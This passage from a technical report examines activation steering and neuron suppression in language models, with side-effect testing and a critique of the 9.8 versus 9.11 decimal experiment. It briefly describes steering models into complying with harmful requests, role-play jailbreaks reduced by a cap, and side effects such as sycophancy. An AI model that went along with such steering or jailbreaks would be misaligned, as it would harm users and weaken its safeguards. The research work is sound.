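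The choice of reference text matters. For example, the currency neuron might average 2 across articles about prices, the same as its value at "rs". Replacing its value with that mean would leave the "berry" answer unchanged, and the user could wrongly conclude that currency had no role in it. A designer should therefore calculate the mean on varied text, preferably at comparable positions, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does by averaging 20,000 samples separately for each token position.

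The evidence against using zero as the replacement value comes mostly from work on larger parts of a model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) replaced the outputs of whole attention heads and MLPs, and found that more of them had to be kept to preserve performance when the replacement was zero. A head's entire output is presumably much less likely to be near zero than one neuron's activation. In the study of neuron circuits in Llama, the main findings held whether the replacement was zero or the mean.

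Because of Monitor's sign condition, suppressing one polarity of a neuron can shift its average activation. Suppose a neuron's activations are 2, −2, 1 and −1, which average zero. Suppressing the positive polarity changes them to 0, −2, 0 and −1, which average −0.75. Each remaining activation is normal, but across the text the neuron now pushes in its negative direction. With 500 neurons, these shifts could add up or cancel out.

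### Other steering controls

A more realistic "off" value can come from another prompt. The user chooses a second prompt, the units and the tokens, and the software copies the activations into the run on the first prompt, much as PatchLens does when a user drags a cell. For "berry", the second prompt could ask how often "the letter r" appears. The first prompt's text stays the same, and its other activations change only if they depend on the copied ones. The model does produce the copied values on the second prompt, but perhaps never in combination with the rest of the first. If the prompts differ in length, the user must also decide which tokens correspond.

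With a sparse autoencoder, the user sets the activation of a single feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first released in 2024, splits the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves. The researchers change one feature in the reconstruction and keep the error and all other features at that layer fixed, so

new residual stream = old residual stream + (*c* − *h*) × **d**

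where *h* is the feature's current activation, *c* is the chosen value and **d** is the feature's direction. They express *c* in multiples of the feature's highest recorded activation. If that maximum is 4 and *h* is 1, a setting of 5 means *c* = 20, and the software adds 19**d**. Interesting results typically required values outside the recorded range, while about 100 times the maximum made the model repeat itself. Monitor's default stays at half of a neuron's near-extreme value, but it applies that to 50 neurons.

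Other controls act on any direction in the residual stream, whether it comes from an autoencoder, a probe or a comparison between prompts. They differ in how they change the current reading, which is how far the residual stream already points in that direction. Neuronpedia's *Steering* documents adding, multiplying and capping, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the formula for clamping. The table shows the reading each method produces for a direction of length 1 and a setting of 3.

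| Method | Reading was 5 | Reading was 1 | Reading was −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Clamp | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply | 15 | 3 | −6 |
| Cap (minimum of 3) | 5 | 3 | 3 |

All four methods change the residual stream at that layer only along the chosen direction. Neuronpedia uses addition by default. The user sets the strength with a slider and sees the original and steered replies side by side. Multiplying to get more of a concept has a drawback, because it makes a negative reading more negative.

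TalkTuner users don't see the steering strength. They pin an attribute such as gender at 0 or 100 per cent, and the software adds a probe's direction with a fixed strength of 8 in layers 20 to 29. The strength is the same whatever the current reading, so "100 per cent" is the setting's label, not a measured result. Chen and colleagues also trained separate control probes, which read attributes slightly less accurately than the reading probes but steered the model better. On 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 could tell which of two answers came from which setting 93 to 100 per cent of the time with the control probes, and 80 to 93 per cent with the reading probes. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and success shows only that the two answers differed in the expected way.

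A cap intervenes only when a reading leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, subtract the average activations of a model playing various characters from its average activations as an ordinary assistant. The result is a direction **v** that measures how assistant-like the model's current state is. They then apply

**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

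where **h** is the residual stream and τ is the lowest permitted reading. If τ is 3 and the reading is 1, the formula adds 2**v**. If the reading is 5, it adds nothing.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of readings from a large set of answers, some in character and some not, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. On jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. They chose the settings using these same measures, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Users can compare the capped Llama with the default one in Neuronpedia's public demo.

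The normal range also depends on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary replies in some language fall below the English minimum, the cap will alter them unnecessarily.

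## Loss of coherence and unintended effects when steering

If strengthening fish neurons produces a story with only one fish, a user may raise the steering strength λ to get more. This usually works at first, but as λ increases further, the story drifts from the request, and eventually the model repeats "fish" or stops writing sentences. Well before that point, steering can also change an answer in ways the user didn't ask for and may not notice.

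### Why strong steering breaks text

Later layers are trained on the activations that earlier layers produce from ordinary text. Strong steering pushes activations outside that range, into states that Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes as possibly "ungrammatical" for the model.

At Monitor's default strength, each clamped activation is within its normal range, but their combined effect can be abnormally large. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10, and each of 50 clamped neurons adds a vector of length 1. If the vectors are orthogonal, their sum has a length of √50, or about 7. But neurons for the same concept probably write in partly similar directions. If their average cosine similarity is 0.1, the sum has a length of √(50 + 50 × 49 × 0.1), or about 17, which is longer than the residual stream.

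Llama rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention part and each MLP, so a large addition shrinks everything else in the stream. If the original stream has length 10 and the addition has length 17 at right angles to it, the new length is √(10² + 17²), or about 20, and rescaling leaves the original content at half its usual size. Doubling the steering strength λ leaves it at 28 per cent. The information from the prompt is still there, but at a much smaller scale than later layers received in training.

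According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effects of steering can accumulate across tokens and push the model's internal state further from natural activations, which leads to repetition, lower fluency and higher perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model). Keeping the state's value along the steering direction within a fixed range was one of the safeguards that consistently improved the text.

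Steering a polysemantic neuron can introduce unrelated concepts. The neuron adds the same output vector whichever of its concepts is present, so a user can't strengthen only one of them. If a user strengthens a "fish" neuron that is also active on the names of ships, a story the model is writing may include a ship.

Steering even a unit with a single meaning affects other units. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change in a later feature as the steering strength times that feature's sensitivity to the steering direction. If the sensitivities were 0.5 for fish, 0.1 for the sea and 0.02 for the Bible, then at a strength of 1 only fish and the sea would change by more than 0.05, Duan's main threshold for counting a feature as disturbed. At a strength of 5, the Bible would too. The approximation holds only for small changes,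 but it shows why side effects that are negligible at a low strength can become noticeable at a higher one.

Later layers may also compensate for steering. Depletion neurons, which remove a direction they detect, could cancel much of a moderate push. A user would see little effect, raise λ, and then get a sudden large effect once the push exceeds what those neurons can remove. When a user suppresses some of the neurons for a concept, others may keep it in the answer, which tempts the user to switch off more neurons, including less relevant ones.

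### How much is too much?

In a 2024 study, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 for every feature and fell steeply outside that range. Anthropic called the range a "sweet spot". The limit of 5 depends on how Anthropic scaled the features, so it can't be applied to another tool.

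*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what readers notice. The researchers made a direction for each of six emotions by averaging a model's activations on Reddit comments that express the emotion and subtracting its average on comments that express others. They added this direction in every layer of a Llama 3 8B variant, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people read 48 answers to one of 19 prompts, with one answer for each combination of emotion and strength. They rated each answer from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility.

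| Target emotion | Its average rating without steering | At the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Comprehensibility began to decline at a strength of about 0.15, most steeply for disgust and surprise. Surprise was the worst case, because steering made the text harder to understand without making it more surprising. Joy peaked at 4.63, at a strength of 0.30, and then fell. The researchers left out strengths above 0.35 because these often produced badly degraded text in preliminary tests, so the full decline would be steeper than their data show.

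Readers also noticed emotions other than the target. Steering towards anger raised their ratings of disgust and sadness, and steering towards fear raised their ratings of sadness. An automatic emotion classifier mostly missed this overlap, although its scores for the target emotions closely followed the human ratings, except for surprise. When the text was steered towards anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. An interface that relied on this classifier could report that steering towards anger had failed when readers could see that it had worked.

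These results are averages, and individual raters agreed only modestly with one another. The study also used single answers instead of conversations. Labarta and colleagues add that the study measured whether people can perceive steering, not whether steering helps them do anything.

Steering can improve the concept score while making the answer worse. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark that Arad and colleagues used, found that with every steering method, answers followed the instruction less well as steering strength increased. In the earlier layers tested, the concept score rose and then fell. In the later layers it mostly kept rising, so a user who watched only that score would see no reason to stop increasing the strength.

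*Steerable by Design* (2026) subtracted concept directions from models that were already expressing those concepts. When the subtracted vector was twice as long as the model's own activation vector, every model had lost most of the concept and nearly all its fluency, whichever method was used. The paper therefore compares methods only at strengths where the model keeps at least 80 per cent of its original fluency. A Monitor user could use the same threshold to decide when to stop strengthening a concept.

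### Steering compared with asking

Monitor users can often get the concept they want by typing a request, and AxBench suggests that this usually works better. For each of 500 concepts in each of four model layers, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten ordinary instructions. They picked the best strength on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the rest. They combined a language model's 0-to-2 ratings for concept (*c*), instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*) with a harmonic mean:

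score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with 2 points for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency scores 1.5. If it ignores the instruction completely, it scores zero, although an ordinary average would be 1.33.

Across two Gemma 2 models, prompting averaged 0.894, while sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. The best steering method, a direction trained on labelled examples to both detect and produce a concept, reached 0.543. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model, well below its scores on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the features scored below 0.2 on both. The gap may well be wider for current models, which follow instructions better.

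Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the features scored poorly partly because of their labels, and Arad and colleagues raised the score with an output filter. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) goes further and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It applies AxBench's ratings to Gemma-2-9B, using material from Stack Exchange forums. *Mind the coherence gap*, however, compared automatic steering in Goodfire's commercial tool with ordinary prompts and found that the steering had serious trouble keeping text coherent.

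Prompting has side effects too. In a small preliminary comparison on abortion and immigration questions, Anthropic found that prompts were about as specific as feature steering. A prompt is easier to inspect, though, because the user can read what they changed.

### Side effects in fluent text

Within Anthropic's sweet spot, the model kept its general knowledge, but steering still had unintended effects. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised measured gender bias by 10 per cent and measured age bias by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the feature about immigration. However, two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested.

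Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured such effects more systematically, and one of their three models was Monitor's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five steering methods to make models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. Then they checked every other kind of behaviour in a set of 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root of the average squared change:

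entanglement = √((Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / *n*)

Changes of 0, 1, −2 and 10 points on four tests give 5.1. Their ordinary average is 2.25, because increases and decreases partly cancel.

Steering barely changed reasoning, where entanglement stayed below 2 per cent in all cases. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user or prolonging a conversation. In Llama, the highest entanglement exceeded 10 per cent. Steering against one type of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A user who tested only reasoning or general knowledge would have missed these changes.

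By default, Siu and colleagues rejected steering directions that changed a model's behaviour too much on ordinary instructions. They measured the change with the KL divergence between the unsteered probabilities *p* of the next token and the steered ones *p*′:

KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *p*′)

If only two tokens are possible and steering changes their probabilities from 90 and 10 per cent to 80 and 20, the divergence is 0.04. A change to 70 and 30 gives 0.12, just over the cut-off of 0.1. Without this cut-off, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on relevant inputs also helped in most cases, but one anti-hallucination setting still made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

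In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision or taking the initiative. Garbled text could exaggerate the measured side effects, so they used only steering strengths that left each model's text intact. They collected 20 answers to each of 96 prompts, and a language model rated each answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points.

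The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, which is too small to notice in a handful of conversations. The researchers needed 1,920 answers per steered behaviour to measure it. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64 per cent of the variation in side effects, so a user who steers towards almost any behaviour should check whether the answers have become more elaborate or terser.

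Side effects weren't always symmetric. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict such an asymmetry. It also explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. A steering direction that isn't very similar to the refusal direction therefore isn't necessarily safe.

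A single overall score can also hide which outputs steering changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared how steering to reduce social stereotypes affected pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, which include chatbots.

### What has been tested on neurons

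Nearly all these studies used features or steering vectors. Tests on single neurons are fewer and smaller. *TopK Language Models* (2025) added a constant to one neuron at every token and found the clearest effects with values between 5 and 30. Raising a "work" neuron produced much more text about work. But the chosen neurons were unusually selective, and the model was designed to keep few neurons active at once.

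*Signal in the Noise* (2025) is more relevant to the problem of polysemantic neurons. It multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 20 in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, to examine how the output shifts towards the concepts linked to each neuron. By its criterion, less than 5 per cent of the neurons in each layer had strong links to several groups of concepts, so the worst cases may be fairly rare. However, Monitor clamps at least 50 neurons at a time, so an intervention may still include some of them.

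The evidence therefore supports the shape of the curve for Monitor but not a particular safe setting, because Anthropic's value of 5, Diallo and colleagues' 0.15 and Monitor's 0.5 are on different scales.

### Garbled text, the wrong subject and hidden changes

Garbled text is the easiest fault to recognise, and the user can usually fix it by lowering the steering strength. It is poor evidence about the steered concept, because almost any large enough change to the model's internals can make its output incoherent.

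Steered text can be fluent but off topic. For example, a user who asks for a cake recipe while steering towards fish may get a well-written paragraph about trout. A fluency score would not detect this problem. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that text from methods that change activations became less fluent as strength rose, while text from one method that changes attention stayed fluent but lost relevance. When the output goes off topic, the user can first lower the steering strength, then look for neurons that respond to the concept but keep the answer on topic when steered.

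Unintended changes are most dangerous when the answer stays fluent and on topic, because they are then hard to notice. When Chen and colleagues asked TalkTuner's chatbot about transport to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that no direct flights were available.

A lower user income could reasonably lead the model to recommend a cheaper connecting flight, but not to deny that direct flights exist, since income has no effect on airline schedules. Someone who saw only the steered answer would have no reason to doubt it, and GPT-4 might have counted it as a success in the researchers' test of control. A participant in TalkTuner's user study found a similar change when a ten-day Maldives itinerary shrank to eight days.

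### A routine for detecting side effects

The user first saves unsteered answers to three sets of prompts: ten where the concept would be welcome, twenty unrelated factual questions, and fifty questions from a capability test such as MMLU. The user then repeats all eighty prompts at several steering strengths, and once more with a written request for the concept instead of steering. The table shows invented results for 50 fish neurons. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 2, and the last column counts answers whose facts differ from those in the unsteered answers.

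| Setting | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Capability test, out of 50 | Changed facts, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, second run | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 40 | 1 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 40 | 2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 38 | 5 |
| λ = 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 31 | 9 |
| λ = 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14 | 18 |
| Written request | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 39 | 2 |

λ = 0.5 would meet the 80 per cent rule, with a fluency of 1.7. But five factual answers changed at that setting, compared with one when the user ran the unsteered model twice. The written request does better on every measure, so steering would be worthwhile here only as an experiment on the neurons.

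In Monitor, setting λ = 0 fully suppresses the neurons rather than leaving them unsteered. A small λ doesn't partly suppress them, because the clamp also raises any activation below the set value. Duan avoided clamping for this reason. A user can test weaker suppression by switching off fewer neurons, for example 50, 100 and 250 instead of 500.

Small differences in scores on the capability test mean little, so it is better to compare the answers with and without steering question by question. If steering turns six right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29 per cent of the time. If it turns ten right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, the figure is about 4 per cent. Finding no changed facts in twenty answers is also only weak evidence that steering preserves facts, since steering that altered facts in 14 per cent of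 answers would still leave all twenty unchanged about one time in twenty.

Some of the unrelated questions should be close to the steered concept. Goyal and Daumé distinguish between preserving general abilities, preserving related behaviour, and preserving that related behaviour when the inputs change. For instance, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones, including those with unusual wording. Given what Siu and colleagues found, it is also worth adding a few political questions and some in which the user states a mistaken belief.

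Perplexity is a useful additional check that takes little compute, as long as it is measured with an unsteered model. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards a chosen language, treats a rise in the target together with a spike in perplexity as a sign of a bad setting. Perplexity can expose garbled text, but it would probably miss the problem in the sentence denying direct flights.

### Showing the results

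With five steering or prompting settings and two unsteered runs, this routine requires 560 answers, far too many to collect in a chat window. The interface should run it in the background and plot concept, instruction and fluency scores as three lines against strength. It could also mark where fluency falls below 80 per cent. The user should be able to click on any point and read the answers behind it, because the scores come from another language model.

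*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) builds several useful parts of such a display into a writing tool. Each slider has sample texts for both ends, so users can see what its label means before they move it. A comparison view highlights words that differ from the original draft, and a reset button returns to it. Because the automatic labels may be wrong, Mallavarapu and Gu treat each control as a hypothesis that the user can test.

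Highlighting every changed word won't be enough to expose a hidden change. Two answers about Hawaii may differ in half their words, and a change from "direct flights are available" to "no direct flights are available" would be one highlighted phrase among many. An interface could use a language model to extract the factual claims from both answers and list the contradictions first. The model may miss some contradictions, so both full answers should stay visible.

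An interface might also warn users before they steer. Using only unsteered text, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken another behaviour in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases that their method flagged. Duan ranked unseen features in Llama-3.1-8B by how cleanly they were predicted to steer. The top-ranked features disturbed fewer other features, but their effects were no more consistent from one text to another. An interface could use such predictions to choose which unrelated prompts to run first.

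## Checking an explanation found in the interface

Side-effect tests can show that suppressing a cluster does not change the rest of a model's behaviour, but they cannot show that the cluster's label explains the original mistake. Transluce tried to test such an explanation in its best-known demonstration of Monitor, which concerns a question about decimals.

### The 9.8 and 9.11 experiment

In July 2024, several leading chatbots became known for comparing decimals incorrectly. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. When Transluce opened a conversation with Llama's mistake in Monitor, the AI linter showed clusters about September 11th, gravity and Bible verses.

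Each theme has an obvious link to the numbers. Americans write September 11th as 9/11, falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and 9:8 and 9:11 could be verses in the same chapter. Unlike gravity, the dates and verses would also explain the mistake, since September 11th comes after September 8th and verse 11 comes after verse 8.

Transluce wrote a larger test to check whether suppressing these neurons helps on more than one question. The digits are chosen from 20, 4 and 4 options, which gives 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 pairs of numbers. Each pair appears in two question templates and in both orders, which makes 320 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 questions. Because of the two orders, a model that always picks the number named first would score exactly 50 per cent.

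| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy | Right answers out of 1,280 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 704 |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | 691–730 |
| Bible verses | 76% | 973 |
| Combined set | 79% | 1,011 |

Transluce reports 77 per cent for the combined set in its text but 79 per cent in its table. If the lower figure is correct, the combined set yields only about 13 more correct answers than the Bible neurons alone, which is too few to show that the extra neurons help.

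The gain from the Bible neurons is much too large to be luck, even though the 1,280 questions reuse the same digits and so aren't independent. It shows that these neurons, as a group, make Llama worse at comparing decimals, and that the improvement depends on which neurons one zeroes. But Llama still gets about 307 questions wrong, more than half as many as before, so something else must contribute to the mistake.

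The result doesn't establish that Llama treats decimals as Bible verses, and Transluce itself raises two other possible explanations. Irrelevant active neurons may interfere with Llama's answers whatever their theme. Or the neurons may be polysemantic, and the improvement may come from suppressing something other than the Bible.

Neuronpedia gives differing descriptions of two sparse autoencoder features from the same model. One language model describes the first feature as "legal code and bible verses", while another describes it as active on standalone numbers and numeric markers, such as section citations. The second feature is described as "religious texts" in one case and as chapter-and-verse markers such as "1:16" in the other. If Monitor's Bible neurons are similar, zeroing them may remove information about how numbers are written.

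Transluce also found a "climbing" cluster, but suppressing it had no effect. A model that confused decimals with climbing grades would make the same mistake, because a 5.11 climb is harder than a 5.9 in the usual American grading system. From the cluster names alone, a user would have had no reason to prefer the Bible explanation to the climbing one.

Trying several clusters also creates a risk of overfitting. If a user suppresses ten clusters in turn and reports the one that fixes the answer, that result will look better than it should, even if all ten clusters are irrelevant. The large test set reduces this risk, but only if the user chooses the neurons before seeing the test results.

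### Later explanations of the mistake

The simplest alternative explanation is that Llama compares 11 with 8 as whole numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to tokenization, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) quotes similar reasoning from another model, Qwen2.5-7B: "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." A model's written reasoning may not reflect the real cause of its answer, but this explanation does not depend on the Bible.

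Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give a more basic reason why such comparisons are difficult. In the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they found a separate representation of each digit but couldn't directly read a number's exact value. A model that stores digits separately has to combine them correctly to identify the larger number.

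Neither account is complete, because Llama's answer also depends on the format of the question. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nearly always got the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 wrong in its chat format and always in a question-and-answer format, but never in a plain format ending in "Answer:". Copying layer 10's attention output from the plain format into a failing one corrected the answer, but copying the output of that layer's MLP, where the neurons are, did not.

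This doesn't refute Transluce's result. Copying an MLP output changes everything in one layer, while Monitor's neurons can come from all 32. Sandoval also tried and failed to correct the mistake by steering eight neurons in the middle layers, but Monitor normally suppresses far more.

Sandoval's evidence also has problems. It covers only five pairs of numbers. Llama made the mistake on two of them, and the repair worked on one. Sandoval reports 1,000 runs of each format, but at a setting where a model nearly always repeats its answer, so these are hardly 1,000 independent tests. The appendix gives a "Q: … A:" prompt as the format that works, but the main text says this format always fails. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both formats.

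The five pairs still challenge the Bible explanation. Llama correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in the question-and-answer format, although 8:7 and 8:12 look just as much like verses as 9:8 and 9:11 do. An association with September 11th could explain an unusually bad result for 9.11, but not mistakes on pairs that look nothing like that date. Breaking down Transluce's results by number would help separate these explanations.

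*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* suggests a different way suppressing neurons could help. It tested Gemma-2-2B-IT on questions such as "Is 9.11 > 9.8?" and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. When the two decimals had different lengths, Gemma was right every time the correct answer was yes, but only 15 per cent of the time when it was no. Its accuracy across both cases was 58 per cent, close to Llama's 55, but this reflects a strong bias towards "Yes" more than an inability to compare.

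Shortly before the last layer, Gemma's activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. The last layer's MLP then pushed the answer towards "Yes". Zeroing 50 of that layer's 9,216 neurons substantially improved accuracy, including on questions not used to choose the neurons. The method chose the neurons by their effect on the answer, without using descriptions of them. If the same neurons had been labelled as relating to scripture, a user of Monitor might have concluded that Gemma was thinking of the Bible.

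Llama could have a similar bias, for example towards the number it reads last. Asking each question in both orders stops such a bias from raising the combined score, but that score doesn't show whether the bias is there. If Llama was right 90 per cent of the time in one order and 20 per cent in the other, its combined score would be 55 per cent. Suppressing neurons might then help by weakening the bias.

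*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found a related gap on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Linear probes could identify the larger number from the models' activations fairly accurately, but the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

Several of these explanations may be true at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a behaviour overdetermined when each of several mechanisms would be enough to produce it, and warns that evidence can then support incompatible explanations. Digit-by-digit comparison could make the mistake likely, and the Bible neurons and the chat format could each make it worse.

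By 2026, leading models answered the original question correctly. In a comparison published by Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all said that 9.11 is not bigger than 9.9. Some earlier models may have overcorrected. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, asked which *version* was bigger, where 9.11 is the right answer because software versions count upwards like verses. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9.11 but gave a wrong explanation. A repair for decimals should therefore also be tested on version numbers.

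### The Carlini and "berry" cases

Transluce gives much less evidence for its other examples. When asked who Nicholas Carlini is, Llama responds that it doesn't know, although he is a well-known researcher in machine-learning security. After Transluce suppressed neurons related to not knowing, Llama's answer included facts about him, but also an interest in poker that Transluce could not confirm.

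The correct facts must have been in the model, since suppressing neurons can't add them. The poker claim may be an obscure fact or an invention, and the steered answer doesn't show which. Asking Llama to guess also produced information about Carlini, so the example doesn't show that a user needs access to the neurons to get it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this kind of refusal with sparse autoencoder features. They asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features with a large value of

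(share of known names on which the feature is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

and, by reversing the subtraction, for features that mark unknown names.

Raising the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question about unknown names, and also refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Raising the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, preventing the model from writing in the "unknown" direction reduced refusals. This experiment is the closest of these to what Transluce did, and its questions included some that Llama couldn't answer correctly. Raising the "known" feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

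So suppressing the neurons for "don't know" probably removes an inhibition against answering, whether or not Llama can answer correctly. To check this, a user could ask about twenty little-known researchers and twenty invented ones, before and after suppression. If Llama then writes biographies for eighteen of the invented researchers, the fact that it also writes one for Carlini is weak evidence that it has stored accurate information about him. The user has to check each claim against an outside source and count correct, false and unverifiable claims separately.

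The "berry" case is weaker still, because the commenter on Transluce's founding letter reported only one question. If suppressing the rupee neurons had merely disturbed the original answer of zero, and Llama had then answered one, two or three at random, it would have been right a third of the time.

The rupee explanation fits the mistake surprisingly well. A berry contains no rupees, so "zero" would be a sensible answer to the question Llama supposedly understood. The commenter could have tested this explanation on other words. If it is right, Llama should also answer zero for the rs in "mirror", which has three, but not for the ts in "butter". Suppressing the neurons should change the first answer to three but not change the second. If suppressing them instead makes Llama say two for both "mirror" and "bread", the correct answer for "berry" was a coincidence.

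### Testing a causal explanation

The first step, before suppressing anything, is to write down what the explanation predicts and what result would count against it. Psychologists adopted the same practice, called preregistration, after many published findings turned out to be false. A prediction is useful if rival explanations don't share it. The table applies this to the Bible neurons.

| Test | Llama reads decimals as verses | Any irrelevant neurons distract Llama | The neurons respond to numbers with separators |
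|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the Bible neurons on new decimals | Better | Better | Better |
| Zero equally active neurons on other themes | Little change | Better | Little change |
| Measure the Bible neurons on version and section numbers | Low activity | Low activity | High activity |

The first row is essentially Transluce's test, and all three explanations predict the same result. The other two rows can tell them apart.

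Next, the user needs new examples that were not used to choose the neurons or the steering strength. For decimals, the examples should include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.95, where the longer number is larger. Otherwise, neurons that merely make Llama choose the shorter number would appear to improve its arithmetic. The user should report accuracy separately for each order and each type of pair, so that a bias like Gemma's shows.

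The comparison neurons need as much care as the test questions. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any one token, so zeroing random ones removes very little. A fairer comparison is with neurons about other themes that are equally active on the same question. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), working with autoencoder features, adds random features to a comparison group until removing them would take away about as much as removing the features under test. If **b** is the vector that the Bible neurons add to the residual stream and **r** the vector from the comparison group, the rule is

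| |**r**| − |**b**| | ≤ τ × |**b**|

If the tolerance τ is 0.1 and **b** has a length of 10, the user would accept any group whose vector has a length between 9 and 11. Twenty such groups make a reasonable test. If the Bible neurons were no different from the others, they would have a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest improvement.

Matching the amount removed may not be enough, because some neurons disrupt a model more than others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also compared its steering directions with control directions that disturbed unrelated answers equally. The intended directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the target behaviour, while the controls had almost none. *SteerCheck* (2026) tested the same steering method and found a larger average effect than for random directions, but the method failed a stricter comparison with a control built to resemble the steering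 direction. Such a control can retain part of the effect it is meant to exclude, so failing this test doesn't prove that the direction is unimportant.

The user should then vary the strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that setting a neuron to zero changes it by a different amount in each case. They compare a neuron's activation *a* on one prompt with its activation *a*′ on a matching prompt that has the opposite answer. If the user sets the neuron to *v*, it has moved this fraction of the way from the first to the second:

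fraction = (*a* − *v*) / (*a* − *a*′)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the first prompt and 0.4 on the second. Setting it to zero moves it 1.25 times the distance from the first value to the second, past anything that either prompt produced. If the activations are 2 and −1, setting it to zero moves it only two-thirds of the distance. Someone running the model in code can test several fractions of the distance, such as a quarter, a half and the whole. A steady improvement as the fraction increases is better evidence than a sudden change at zero.

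Ahmad and colleagues also found neurons that normally oppose the one they were testing. In four models, when they weakened a neuron that helped the model judge statements true or false, many of these neurons opposed it less, and some eventually began to support the original answer. Suppressing an important neuron can therefore change the answer less than expected.

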